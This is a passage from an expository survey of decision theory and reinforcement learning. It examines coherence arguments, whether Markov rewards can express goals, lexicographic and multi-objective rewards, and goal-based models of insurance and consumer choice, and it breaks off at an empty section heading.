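John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they have an equal chance of starting with mushroom, which they can swap for anchovy, or with anchovy, which they can swap for pepperoni. With the vetoes they keep what they have, so David's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 and John's is 1.5. If they both give up those vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and David's expected utility rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. As a committee, they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

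If one swap is more likely than the other, this contract may leave one member worse off. Suppose the members start with mushroom with probability 1/4 and anchovy with probability 3/4. Giving up both vetoes would lower David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. If David gives up his veto with probability 1/3, the chance of anchovy stays at 3/4 and a 1/4 chance of pepperoni replaces the 1/4 chance of mushroom, which raises each member's expected utility by 0.25.

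They argue that such a gain is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. The small-improvement argument involves preferences of this kind, so their claim applies to the agents discussed in the previous section.

Wentworth and Lorell list several gaps in their argument. David and John ignore the future when they vote on swaps but consider it when they sign the contract. They must also share beliefs about which offers will come, and they may have to revise the contract when they learn more.

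The first gap is important because an agent that looks ahead can get these gains without a contract. In the example with even chances, it can compare whole plans and reject any plan that is worse for both members than another. This rules out using both vetoes. The agent may choose any of the three remaining plans: allowing both swaps, which gives David and John expected utilities of (2.5, 2); allowing only the swap to anchovy, which gives (3, 1); or allowing only the swap to pepperoni, which gives (1.5, 2.5).

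Each of these plans maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities, as we would expect from the theorem about policies in the section on bargaining. So whichever plan the agent picks, it behaves in this problem like an expected utility maximiser. To that extent Wentworth's later view is right. But the agent's preferences don't determine the weights, and it may act on different weights in a later problem that it didn't foresee. Avoiding waste therefore makes an agent behave as if its preferences were complete, but only across the choices it can plan for together.

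### Utility over whole histories

All these arguments assume that we can tell when an agent has lost something. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how much depends on this. Suppose an agent's utility can depend on everything that has happened and everything it has done. For any agent, we can then define a function that gives 1 point whenever the agent does what it would in fact do after that history, and 0 points for anything else:

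U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent maximises this function whatever it does. A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind, and so does the candidate who pays the dean 60 dollars to end up back where they started. An agent that follows Thornley's policy also maximises one, even though no utility function on plans alone fits its preferences.

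If utility can depend on whole histories, any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility. A money pump argument therefore has to limit what utility can depend on. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. The candidate then can't escape the argument by claiming that "a full professorship less 20 dollars" is a different outcome depending on whether they could have kept the 20 dollars. Wentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considers only values that depend on the state of the world at a final time.

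With such a limit, the arguments apply to an agent that wants to keep its money or to fulfil goals A and B, and doesn't care how it gets there. But they assume that the agent wants these things, and Shah concludes that we can't infer from an agent's intelligence alone that it has goals. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem remains useful as advice for agents that already have probabilities and a complete, consistent ranking of outcomes. Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, saying that the arguments still give a reason to expect advanced AI systems to become more goal-directed. Pressure to become more goal-directed is plausible for a system that already wants something and can notice that it is wasting it, but it wouldn't affect the twitching robot, which has nothing to waste.

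## Goals pursued over time and what rewards can express

Agents usually pursue their goals over many steps, and the steps that best serve each goal separately may not combine into a good plan. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a rat and three cheeses. One route is best if the rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and another if it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes takes the rat straight to the big cheese, so it misses both small ones. A rat that wants all three should combine its goals first, then find the best route, which collects the small cheeses on the way to the big one.

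Researchers often express the combined goal as a reward, a number the agent receives at each step. Whether rewards can express every goal depends largely on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about time.

### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, the standard model of a task is a Markov decision process. It has four parts:

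- a set of states the agent can be in
- a set of actions
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

"Markov" means that the past matters only through the current state. A Markov reward therefore can't depend on how the agent reached that state, unless the state description includes that history.

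The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words of a language. Rewards get their meaning from how their sums rank policies, so a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, and two reward functions that produce the same ranking express the same goal.

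The comparison is useful when an agent adds intermediate goals. Suppose a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours also tries to beat the previous day's time. If the runner earns a point for each minute gained and loses none for minutes lost, they can earn points forever by slowing down and speeding up again. Deducting a point for each minute lost removes this incentive. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that extra rewards can change the best policy unless, as with these deductions included, they equal the change in some quantity from one state to the next.

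### A task that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tested the hypothesis on tasks that divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses such a task if the acceptable policies all share the highest value and the unacceptable ones all have lower values.

One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions. Imagine a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms, pressing a left or a right button in each. It should press left in one room and right in the other, and it doesn't matter which is which. A Markov reward depends only on the room and the button, so each policy's value is one amount for the first room plus another for the second. Therefore

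V(left, left) + V(right, right) = V(left, right) + V(right, left).

If the two acceptable policies on the right-hand side both have the highest possible value, the two on the left-hand side must have it too, so no Markov reward can make only the acceptable policies best. The same restriction applies to additive goals, so an agent with such goals is always indifferent between Plan 3 (both goals or neither) and Plan 4 (A only or B only).

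Abel and colleagues proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express. Not every finite environment has one, although Abel and Ho say so in their informal summary. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any task defined by which actions are acceptable.

The problem also arises outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, rewards could express only some of the sets. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. The designer needs to know the environment, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

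The robot's task becomes easy to express as a reward if the state records which button the robot pressed last. The reward can then be 1 for pressing the other button and 0 for pressing the same one again.

### The fifth axiom

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when a Markov reward can express a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, which are sequences of the agent's observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, some utility function on histories represents them, and the reward for each step can be the utility that the step adds.

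Such a reward can handle goals that interact. For the agent with desirabilities 10, 6, 3 and 0, fulfilling B earns 4 after A but 3 before it, so the reward is Markov only if the state records whether the agent has fulfilled A.

To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal indifference. Let X and Y be two possible futures, and let t be a step that comes before either of them. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

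u(t, then X) − u(t, then Y) = γ(t) × [u(X) − u(Y)],

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse the difference or create one. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r with

u(t, then X) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(X).

Someone on holiday who wants to see a museum once and a beach once violates the fifth axiom. On the first day, the two visits are equally good. After a day at the museum, the beach is better than the museum again. The difference in value between the two futures has grown from zero to a positive number, which is impossible if it can only change by being multiplied by a factor γ(t).

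This preference is not irrational, and it is compatible with all four original axioms. Temporal indifference is therefore better understood as a condition on how we describe the agent's situation than as a requirement of rationality. If the description includes which sights the person has already seen, a Markov reward function can reward only first visits.

Which axiom a task violates can also depend on what we count as an outcome. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure in the two-state task to temporal indifference, while Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, suggests that such tasks violate independence. Both can be right. If outcomes are whole histories, the robot's preferences are consistent with independence. If outcomes are instead single button presses, a policy is a lottery over presses in the two rooms. A coin toss between the two acceptable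 policies is then the same lottery as a coin toss between the two unacceptable ones, so the preferences violate independence.

### When several rewards reduce to one

A designer can also give an agent a separate reward function for each goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider agents that rank policies by their expected totals for each reward. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if that reward is a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

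They apply this to four other ways of ranking policies:

- lexicographically
- by the lowest of the expected totals
- by how many of the totals reach set thresholds
- by one total, subject to a minimum for another.

None of these reduces to a single reward, except in special cases such as when one reward always has the lowest total.

The theorem requires the single reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to make the right one best. If the reward only has to make one policy best, and that policy takes a fixed action in each state, a suitable reward always exists, because it can be 1 when the agent takes the action that policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Shah's utility function over histories works in the same way. Skalse and Abate use the stricter test because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect ones correctly.

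They compare their result to Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi considered all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, whereas they consider only the lotteries that policies can produce in a given environment.

A better memory would not help an agent that ranks policies by their lowest expected total. Like an agent that multiplies expected fulfilments, it ranks Plan 4 above both of the plans that Plan 4 mixes, which violates independence.

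Memory does help if the agent applies a formula to the rewards it actually receives and then takes the expectation. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total reward satisfies the four axioms, but whether it should take a gamble depends on how much it has already earned. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a total equal to a curved function of the original total, so the designer has to add a running total to the state.

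They also discuss goals about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. A reward can express this goal in any one environment, but someone must first work out which states the agent can return from. Except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses such a goal in every environment.

Miura shows that several rewards with thresholds can express the robot's task without any memory. Suppose each press of the right button gives a first reward of 1 and a second reward of −1, with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy is acceptable if its first total is at least 2 and its second is at least −8. Always pressing left fails because its first total is 0, and always pressing right fails because its second total is −10. The two alternating policies pass, with first totals of about 4.7 and 5.3 and second totals of about −4.7 and −5.3.

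However, the thresholds apply to expected totals. A robot that tosses a coin before every press has an expected total of 5, so it meets them too, even though it will often press the same button twice in a row. An agent with an aspiration can likewise meet its goal on average while failing in every outcome.

### Combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not"

*A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) shows how to combine tasks that an agent has already learned. The tasks share an environment in which actions have no random effects, and each attempt stops when the agent chooses one of several end states. Tasks differ only in which end states give a high reward and which give a low one. At each end state, "A or B" gives the higher of the two tasks' rewards, "A and B" gives the lower, and "not A" swaps high and low.

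For example, suppose one task is to reach the left side of a map and another is to reach the bottom. "Left and bottom" gives the high reward only in the bottom-left corner. Earlier researchers had approximated "and" by averaging the two rewards, which also gives partial credit for reaching the left side or the bottom alone.

To solve combined tasks immediately, the agent must learn more than an ordinary value function, which reflects only the most convenient end state that gives the high reward. If two tasks share an end state that isn't the most convenient one for either, their value functions contain no information about how to reach it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a separate value for reaching each end state. It can then apply the operations for "and", "or" and "not" to these values without further learning.

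Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) simplify the method in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*. A task is a set of desired end states, so "and" is the overlap of two sets and "or" is their union. The agent only needs to learn two tasks, one in which every end state is desired and one in which none is. With 16 end states, the original method required it to learn four more.

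Chance breaks the method. Suppose an agent has three actions:

- The first reaches A with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails.
- The second reaches B with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails.
- The third reaches A or B with probability 0.5 each.

The first action is best for A and the second is best for B. The third is best for "A or B" because it is certain to succeed, but an agent that judges actions by each goal separately will never choose it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, with n end states, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of desired end states may require a different action. For 16 end states, there are 65,535 such sets.

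An agent that uses these combined tasks still maximises expected utility, since every combined task has its own reward function. But with only two levels of reward at the end, the agent can't express that A matters more than B. Each attempt also stops at one end state, so "and" can only describe features of that state. "Blue cheese and pink cheese" means a single place that has both, so it can't describe the task of a rat that must visit two places in turn.

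### Goals with an order in time

Linear temporal logic can express the rat's goal, because it adds words such as "eventually" and "always" to "and", "or" and "not". The rat should eventually reach the blue cheese, eventually the pink one and eventually the big one. The logic can also express the goal of a guard on patrol, who should always eventually return to each of two posts and never hit an obstacle. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) argues that a reward function for such a patrol would be hard for people to interpret and might not match the real objective.

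These goals don't conflict with the four axioms, since an agent can maximise its probability of satisfying the formula. The difficulty is again memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that for a class of goals that includes those of temporal logic, ordinary reward functions, averaged over the long run, can't always make the right policies best, even when the designer knows all the probabilities.

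A reward machine solves this problem by keeping an internal state that records the agent's progress. For example, the machine could record which cheeses the rat has already collected. A related method, Skill Machines, works in stages and at each stage gives the agent a task built from "and", "or" and "not". Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested it on errands in a simulated office, such as delivering coffee before collecting the mail.

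Temporal logic lets a designer specify the order in which things should happen, but each goal is either met or not, so the designer still needs weights to express degrees of success or the relative importance of goals.

### Whether a single reward is enough

In 2021, David Silver and colleagues proposed in *Reward is enough* that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximise reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour when safety is critical.

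The part of the dispute about which goals a reward can express is a disagreement over which axioms to accept. Anyone who accepts the four axioms for preferences over histories must also accept that one number per step is enough, provided the reward may depend on the past. The table shows where different objectives violate the axioms.

| Objective | Axiom it violates | Does memory help? |
|---|---|---|
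| See each of two sights once | Temporal indifference | Yes |
| Maximise the expected square root of total reward | Temporal indifference | Yes |
| Maximise the lowest of several expected totals | Independence | No |
| Maximise one expected total, with a limit on another | Independence and continuity | No |
| Put safety before everything else | Continuity | No |
| Leave some trade-offs unranked | Completeness | No |

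Critics can also make a practical objection that doesn't depend on any axiom. Even if a suitable reward exists, a designer may choose the wrong weights, and the agent may then give up more safety for speed than anyone intended. This is a good reason to keep the goals separate while designing and testing an agent, but it doesn't rule out a single reward that expresses the right goal.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom. It builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, which shows that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can be represented by a list of utilities compared lexicographically. The paper adds an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a specified disaster makes an option worse than every safe one. If continuity still holds among the safe options, two numbers are enough to represent the agent's preferences.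 The agent prefers the option with the higher probability of avoiding the disaster, and breaks ties by expected utility given that the disaster is avoided.

Shakerinava and colleagues argue that lexicographic objectives are better behaved than maximising reward subject to a limit on risk. Suppose a fast route carries a 20% risk, a slow route carries none, and the limit is 10%. The best permitted policy is to toss a fair coin between the routes. The mixture then ranks above both of its parts, which violates independence. They prove that in lexicographic problems, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. However, their proof requires discounting on every scale, and their model of safety doesn't discount the chance of disaster.

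In one example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent on a small grid gives up a high reward to take a safer path. From another square, both directions are equally safe, so it goes where the reward is higher. Exact ties are rare outside such grids, which is the usual objection to lexicographic choice. They accept that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when the agent cannot trade off its objectives, which may be uncommon in practice.

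### Artificial agents and hard choices

The last row of the table concerns agents with no settled trade-off between their goals. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents cannot recognise this situation because their designers build them to optimise. An agent that maximises a weighted sum always ranks one option above the other or ranks them equally. Self-driving cars commonly choose a path this way, and engineers set the weights on safety, comfort and progress by testing. Wang notes that nobody claims these weights represent a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

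Listing the Pareto-optimal options doesn't solve the problem either. Two options can both be on the list because they are equally good, because the agent has no preference between them, or because each is better on some goal even though one is far better overall. Wang's example of the last case is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

The list can still be useful if people make the final decision. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, transport distances and regional differences in access. They then identified the policies that no other policy dominated and left the choice among them to policymakers.

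Wang's argument applies to agents with a single utility function. An agent with a set of them, like the one whose weight on A ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, can distinguish options it can't rank from options that are equally good. Wang also explores an ensemble as a possible solution. If the set doesn't reflect real uncertainty about the trade-off, the agent will report hard choices where there are none and miss real ones.

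An agent that recognises a hard choice still has to resolve it. Wang uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. People facing such choices can sometimes form a preference by deliberating, without learning any new facts. Wang argues that AI agents lack the autonomy to do this, because they would have to modify their own objectives. They could still pick an option arbitrarily, which seems acceptable for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona but not for the student's choice. Letting agents revise their objectives might help them choose better, but the people who set those objectives could no longer rely on them.

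## Goals that depend on the situation

Most of the theories so far take an agent's goals and their weights as given. But people have far more goals than they consider in any one decision, and which ones they consider can change with the setting. Some researchers therefore ask how an agent arrives at the goals and weights it uses in a particular decision.

In *Multiple Objectives*, Ellis describes a gap in the usual explanation of action, that people do what best satisfies their desires given their beliefs. A traveller's desire to be on time would explain taking the bus, but the same traveller's desire to save the fare would explain walking just as well. The usual explanation doesn't specify which desires are relevant to the choice, or how desires that favour different options together lead to one of them. The four axioms don't fill this gap, because they apply only to an agent that already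 has preferences between whole options. The gap is also no reason to reject any of the axioms.

### Plans and active goals

Krantz and Kunreuther (2007), in *Goals and plans in decision making*, propose a model in which people judge plans by the goals they serve, and the context affects which goals are active and how much each one matters.

Decision theorists usually describe a choice with a table that has a row for each option and a column for each possible event. Each cell contains a whole outcome, which combines the results for every goal. Krantz and Kunreuther also give each plan a row, but their columns are the active goals. Each cell contains a decision weight, which is often just the probability that the plan will achieve the goal.

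Their main example is a homeowner deciding whether to buy flood insurance. Each year there is an 85% chance of no flood, a 9% chance of a flood that does little damage, a 4% chance of a damaging flood and a 2% chance of a destructive one. The table shows five of the homeowner's eight goals.

| Plan | Feel justified | Avoid even a small loss | Avoid a major loss | Avoid a catastrophic loss | Avoid constant anxiety |
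|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy insurance | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Don't buy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0 |

The premium for flood insurance is a small loss, and buyers feel justified in paying it only if a flood comes. An owner without insurance avoids a catastrophic loss unless a destructive flood comes.

Each active goal also has a value, v. One way to evaluate a plan is to multiply each decision weight, w, by the value of its goal and add up the results:

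U(plan) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

Krantz and Kunreuther offer this as one of several possible rules. If the values never changed and the decision weights were probabilities, the rule would be expected utility maximisation with an additive utility function. A combination of goals can have its own column if people naturally think of it as one goal, such as insuring a coastal house against both wind and water.

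The model differs from expected utility theory mainly because the values of goals depend on the context. Suppose only three goals are active. Just after a flood, feeling justified has a value of 1, avoiding catastrophe 10 and avoiding anxiety 2. Buying insurance scores 0.15 + 10 + 2 = 12.15, and not buying scores 0.85 + 9.8 + 0 = 10.65. After several dry years, the value of avoiding anxiety has fallen to 0.5 and that of feeling justified has risen to 2. Buying now scores 10.8 and not buying 11.5, so the owner cancels the policy, although a flood is as likely as before. If avoiding catastrophe had a value of 100, the owner would keep the policy, by 100.8 to 99.7.

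The options can also change an agent's goals. A diner at a new restaurant may read the menu and form a new goal, such as eating ostrich livers in garlic butter.

### Evidence from insurance

Krantz and Kunreuther use the model to explain three patterns in how people buy insurance.

First, many people pay a lot to insure against small losses by choosing a low deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears. In one example, a homeowner pays 80 dollars a year to lower her deductible from 500 to 250 dollars. If she makes a claim about once in 25 years, this saves her at most 10 dollars a year on average. When Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner raised the minimum deductible for car collision policies from 50 to 100 dollars, the public objected and the state had to reverse the change, although it had reportedly saved customers millions.

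Some people pay extra for the prospect of getting money back. *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which people chose between two disability policies. One cost 1,000 dollars and had a 600-dollar deductible. The other cost 1,600 dollars and had no deductible, but refunded 600 dollars to anyone who made no claim. A majority chose the second policy, although the first never costs more in total and lets the buyer invest the 600 dollars in the meantime.

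Second, people neglect insurance against disasters. In 1968 the US government began offering subsidised flood insurance in high-risk areas, but few people wanted it. Many who bought it after a flood cancelled it when several years passed without another flood, although most people said the risk was about the same as before.

Third, people pay more to insure things they love. In *The Affection Effect in Insurance Decisions*, Hsee and Kunreuther (2000) asked people to imagine shipping two vases that had cost 200 dollars each. The vases were in the same box, so either both would break or neither would. The owner loved one vase and felt it was worth 800 dollars, but felt the other was worth only 200. Only one could be insured. Insurance cost 12 dollars for the loved vase and 10 dollars for the other, and both policies had the same financial benefit. Even so, 63.5% chose to insure the loved vase.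 Hsee and Kunreuther suggest that the payment serves as consolation. They also found that people would go to more trouble to claim a fixed sum for a damaged object if they loved it.

The vase choice was hypothetical, but studies of warranties suggest the same conclusion. Krantz and Kunreuther report that, in one study, people thought an object they loved was less likely to need repair, yet were more willing to buy a warranty for it. This counts against the idea that affection simply makes damage seem more likely. In two field surveys, Huysentruyt and Read, in *How do people value extended warranties?*, found that customers greatly overestimated both the likelihood and the cost of a breakdown. These errors alone did not explain the purchases, and the emotional benefits customers expected were the best predictor of whether they bought a warranty.

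### Whether more attributes would explain it

A utility function for money alone fits this evidence badly. Krantz and Kunreuther consider a household whose utility for total assets of A dollars is 1 − e^(−A/100,000). The household has a one in 400 chance of losing a home worth 200,000 dollars, which is an expected loss of 500 dollars. It would pay up to about 1,585 dollars to insure that home. For a home worth 100,000 dollars, the expected loss is 250 dollars, but the household would pay less than 430. Since many insurers charge at least twice the expected loss, the household would leave the cheaper home uninsured.

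Small deductibles are even harder to explain. A household with this kind of utility function would pay twice the expected loss to remove a 100-dollar deductible only if it were so averse to risk that it would also prefer 70 dollars for certain to a 60% chance of winning billions.

An obvious repair is to include the owner's feelings in the outcomes. If there is a 5% chance that the vases will break, paying 2 dollars more to insure the loved vase makes sense for an owner who would value the consolation at 40 dollars or more. Such an owner can satisfy all four axioms. Krantz and Kunreuther accept in *Goals and Plans in Protective Decision Making* (2006), an earlier version of their paper, that a multi-attribute utility function may represent the trade-offs if goals are stable.

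A fixed utility function could also explain why people cancel flood insurance. They may lose sleep over being uninsured just after a flood but not years later, so insurance brings them less relief, even if their trade-off between money and anxiety hasn't changed. In Krantz and Kunreuther's explanation, avoiding anxiety instead becomes less important to them.

The effect of default options is harder to explain this way. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both introduced cheaper car insurance with a limited right to sue. In New Jersey, drivers had to ask for the full right, and only about 20% did. In Pennsylvania, drivers had the full right unless they gave it up, and about 75% kept it. Johnson and colleagues found the same pattern when they randomly assigned people to different defaults.

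Some drivers may have taken the default as advice, which would give them a reason to follow it. Otherwise, a utility function fits these choices only if departing from the default is itself an attribute of the outcome. With enough attributes of this kind, any behaviour would maximise some utility function, as Shah showed for utility over whole histories. How finely to distinguish outcomes is one of the questions that decision theory has to answer, according to Buchak's (2009) review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*. One reasonable test is whether people would still care about the difference after thinking about it. Consolation could pass this test, but few drivers would say that they value the right to sue because it was the default.

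### Changing goals and the axioms

Krantz and Kunreuther conclude that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose, and that there may be no settled preferences beforehand for a utility function to represent. This doesn't by itself contradict any axiom. Someone may prefer X to Y in one context, Y to Z in another and Z to X in a third, and still satisfy all four axioms within each context.

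Such a person can still waste money. At an airport, insurance for a single flight costs $5 to $10 per $100,000 of cover, so $500,000 of cover costs at least $25. A general accident policy with the same flight cover and many other benefits costs about $12 a month. Travellers may buy the flight insurance because the airport makes them anxious, and regret it at home.

Krantz and Kunreuther therefore advise people to ask whether a goal would still matter to them in another setting, and to consider costs over different periods. A lower deductible that costs 80 dollars a year costs less than 2 dollars a week, but 800 dollars over ten years. But they don't dismiss emotional goals. A couple renting a car may sensibly pay 2 dollars a day for full cover if one of them would otherwise worry throughout the holiday.

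This is good advice, but it doesn't determine which setting should count, because people at home may underrate their anxiety just as people at the airport overrate the danger.

Some of the decision rules that Krantz and Kunreuther discuss violate an axiom even when the context stays the same. They give an example with three insurance policies:

| Policy | Protection against catastrophe | Protection against modest losses | Low price |
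|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | OK | Poor |
| B | OK | Poor | Excellent |
| C | Poor | Excellent | OK |

Suppose a customer compares two policies at a time and chooses the one that is better on more goals. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two goals to one. Another customer gives large differences extra weight by cubing the number of steps between ratings. B is two steps better than A on price, which counts as 8, and one step worse on each of the other two goals, which counts as 2 in total. So for this customer B beats A, and in the same way C beats B and A beats C.

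Both customers violate transitivity. Krantz and Kunreuther hold that people can use such rules without violating any compelling principle of rationality. The money-pump argument against circular preferences is a strong reply, at least when the context is fixed and the customer knows which offers are coming. Both rules also fail to help a customer who sees all three policies at once, since each policy is preferred to one of the others but not to the other.

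Krantz and Kunreuther suspect that people often use thresholds instead. A homeowner might accept any plan with at least a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and so decide not to buy flood insurance. Krantz and Kunreuther cite an experiment in which people faced a 1% chance of losing 10 dollars. Over a quarter would pay nothing for insurance, while about a fifth would pay at least four times the expected loss of 10 cents. We would expect this split if some people's thresholds were above 99% and others' were below, but it doesn't show that they were using thresholds. A fixed probability threshold violates independence, as a satisficer's fixed threshold does.

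### Shafer's constructive decision theory

Glenn Shafer, who developed a theory of evidence called belief functions, also doubts that people have utilities that exist before anyone measures them. He wrote a paper about this in the early 1980s but published it only decades later. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) explains the argument with the example of buying a car. The car's utility depends on whether the buyer will stay healthy and keep their driving licence, so anyone who assigns it a number has already made judgements about probabilities. A more detailed description of the future might lead to a different number. Shafer calls this the problem of small worlds.

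In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of owning the car is an average over the more detailed possibilities, so its desirability always agrees with theirs. But this assumes that the buyer has probabilities and desirabilities for all those possibilities, which Shafer doubts. He proposes that people instead adopt goals by conscious deliberation and value each one regardless of what else happens.

To score an act, the agent considers the evidence about each goal A. The belief in A, Bel(A), is the degree to which the evidence supports A. The plausibility of A, Pl(A), is 1 minus the degree to which it supports not A. If there is no evidence either way, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1. The agent gives each goal a weight w and takes the expected weight of the goals that the act achieves, minus the expected weight of those it rules out. Apart from a constant, this equals

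U(act) = w₁ × [Bel(A₁) + Pl(A₁)] + … + wₙ × [Bel(Aₙ) + Pl(Aₙ)].

Suppose someone looking for a flat gives quiet a weight of 6 and a short commute a weight of 3. A former tenant says the first flat is quiet. There is a 70% chance the tenant is reliable, and otherwise the report is no evidence either way. The belief that the flat is quiet is therefore 0.7, and the plausibility is 1. The commute is certain to be long, so the first flat scores 6 × (0.7 + 1) + 3 × (0 + 0) = 10.2. The second flat has a short commute and a known 50% chance of being quiet, so it scores 6 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 3 × (1 + 1) = 12, and the person should take it.

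Denœux applies the rule to a program that must identify which of three classes an object belongs to, but may name more than one. Its goals are to include the true class while naming at most one class, at most two, and at most three, with weights of 1, 1 and 2. The evidence gives 0.6 to "first or second", 0.2 to "second or third" and 0.2 to all three together. Naming the first and second classes scores (0.6 + 1) × 3 = 4.8. Naming only the second scores (0 + 1) × 4 = 4, and naming all three scores (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. The program therefore names the first and second classes.

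If the evidence gives exact probabilities, belief and plausibility both equal the probability. Denœux shows that the rule is then expected utility maximisation, where an outcome's utility is the total weight of the goals it fulfils. This utility function has the same form as the lists of weighted formulas in an earlier section, so it can also represent goals that interact. When probabilities are known, Shafer's theory therefore keeps all four axioms and changes only the account of where utilities come from.

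When probabilities are unknown, the theory can violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose an urn contains red, blue and green balls in unknown proportions, and winning a prize has a weight of 1. A bet on red scores 0 + 1 = 1 and a bet that cannot win scores 0, so the agent prefers to bet on red. Now suppose both bets also win on blue. The first becomes a bet on red or blue and the second a bet on blue alone. Both score 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. By the sure-thing principle, adding the same winning colour to both bets should not have changed the agent's preference. Indifference is a poor result here because the bet on red or blue wins whenever the bet on blue does and may also win when it doesn't.

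An agent can accept Shafer's account of goals without using this rule for ignorance. In *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, Denœux and Shenoy (2019) find Shafer's theory intriguing but conclude that it needs more development before people can use it for practical decisions.

### Choosing a strategy for the goals

Economists who predict what people will buy usually assume that each product's utility depends on its features. *Individuals' Decisions in the Presence of Multiple Goals* (Dellaert, Swait and colleagues, 2017) adds an earlier stage, in which people decide which goals to pursue and what counts as achieving them. For example, they might maximise one goal and require only a minimum level of another.

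One of their examples is a person choosing a dessert who wants something tasty but doesn't want to gain weight. On most evenings the person might require a minimum level of both and choose tropical fruit. On a special evening they might consider only taste and choose a chocolate brownie mousse. In a more general case, the person chooses the option x that maximises

w₁G₁(x) + w₂G₂(x), subject to G₃(x) ≥ τ,

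where each G is the level of fulfilment of one goal and τ is the minimum for the third. There may also be limits on features such as price. If the preferred option fails a further requirement, such as fitting the budget, the person revises the goals, the strategy or the limits.

Dellaert and colleagues describe goal-based models as still at an early stage, but report an encouraging test. Researchers fitted one to people's choices among hypothetical digital cameras, then used it to predict a separate group's choices among real ones. It predicted these choices much better than a standard model that sorts people into groups with different tastes. This supports including goals in the model, but people could still have fixed utility functions with thresholds built in.

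If the goals and strategy stay fixed and outcomes are certain, this procedure is compatible with a utility function that ranks every option that meets the minimum above every option that doesn't. Under uncertainty, the agent can still maximise the expected value of such a function. But if it applies the minimum to the expected level of the goal instead, as agents that maximise one reward subject to a limit on another do, it violates independence.

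The model departs further from expected utility theory when the available options change the goals. Dellaert and colleagues suggest that people who see few desirable partners may give up looking for a long-term relationship and seek short-term ones instead. If an attractive candidate then appears, they might return to their original goal and rank everyone else differently. No single ranking of candidates can represent these choices, although each set of options may have a consistent ranking. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes one ranking that applies whatever else is available.

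### Goals as models of the world

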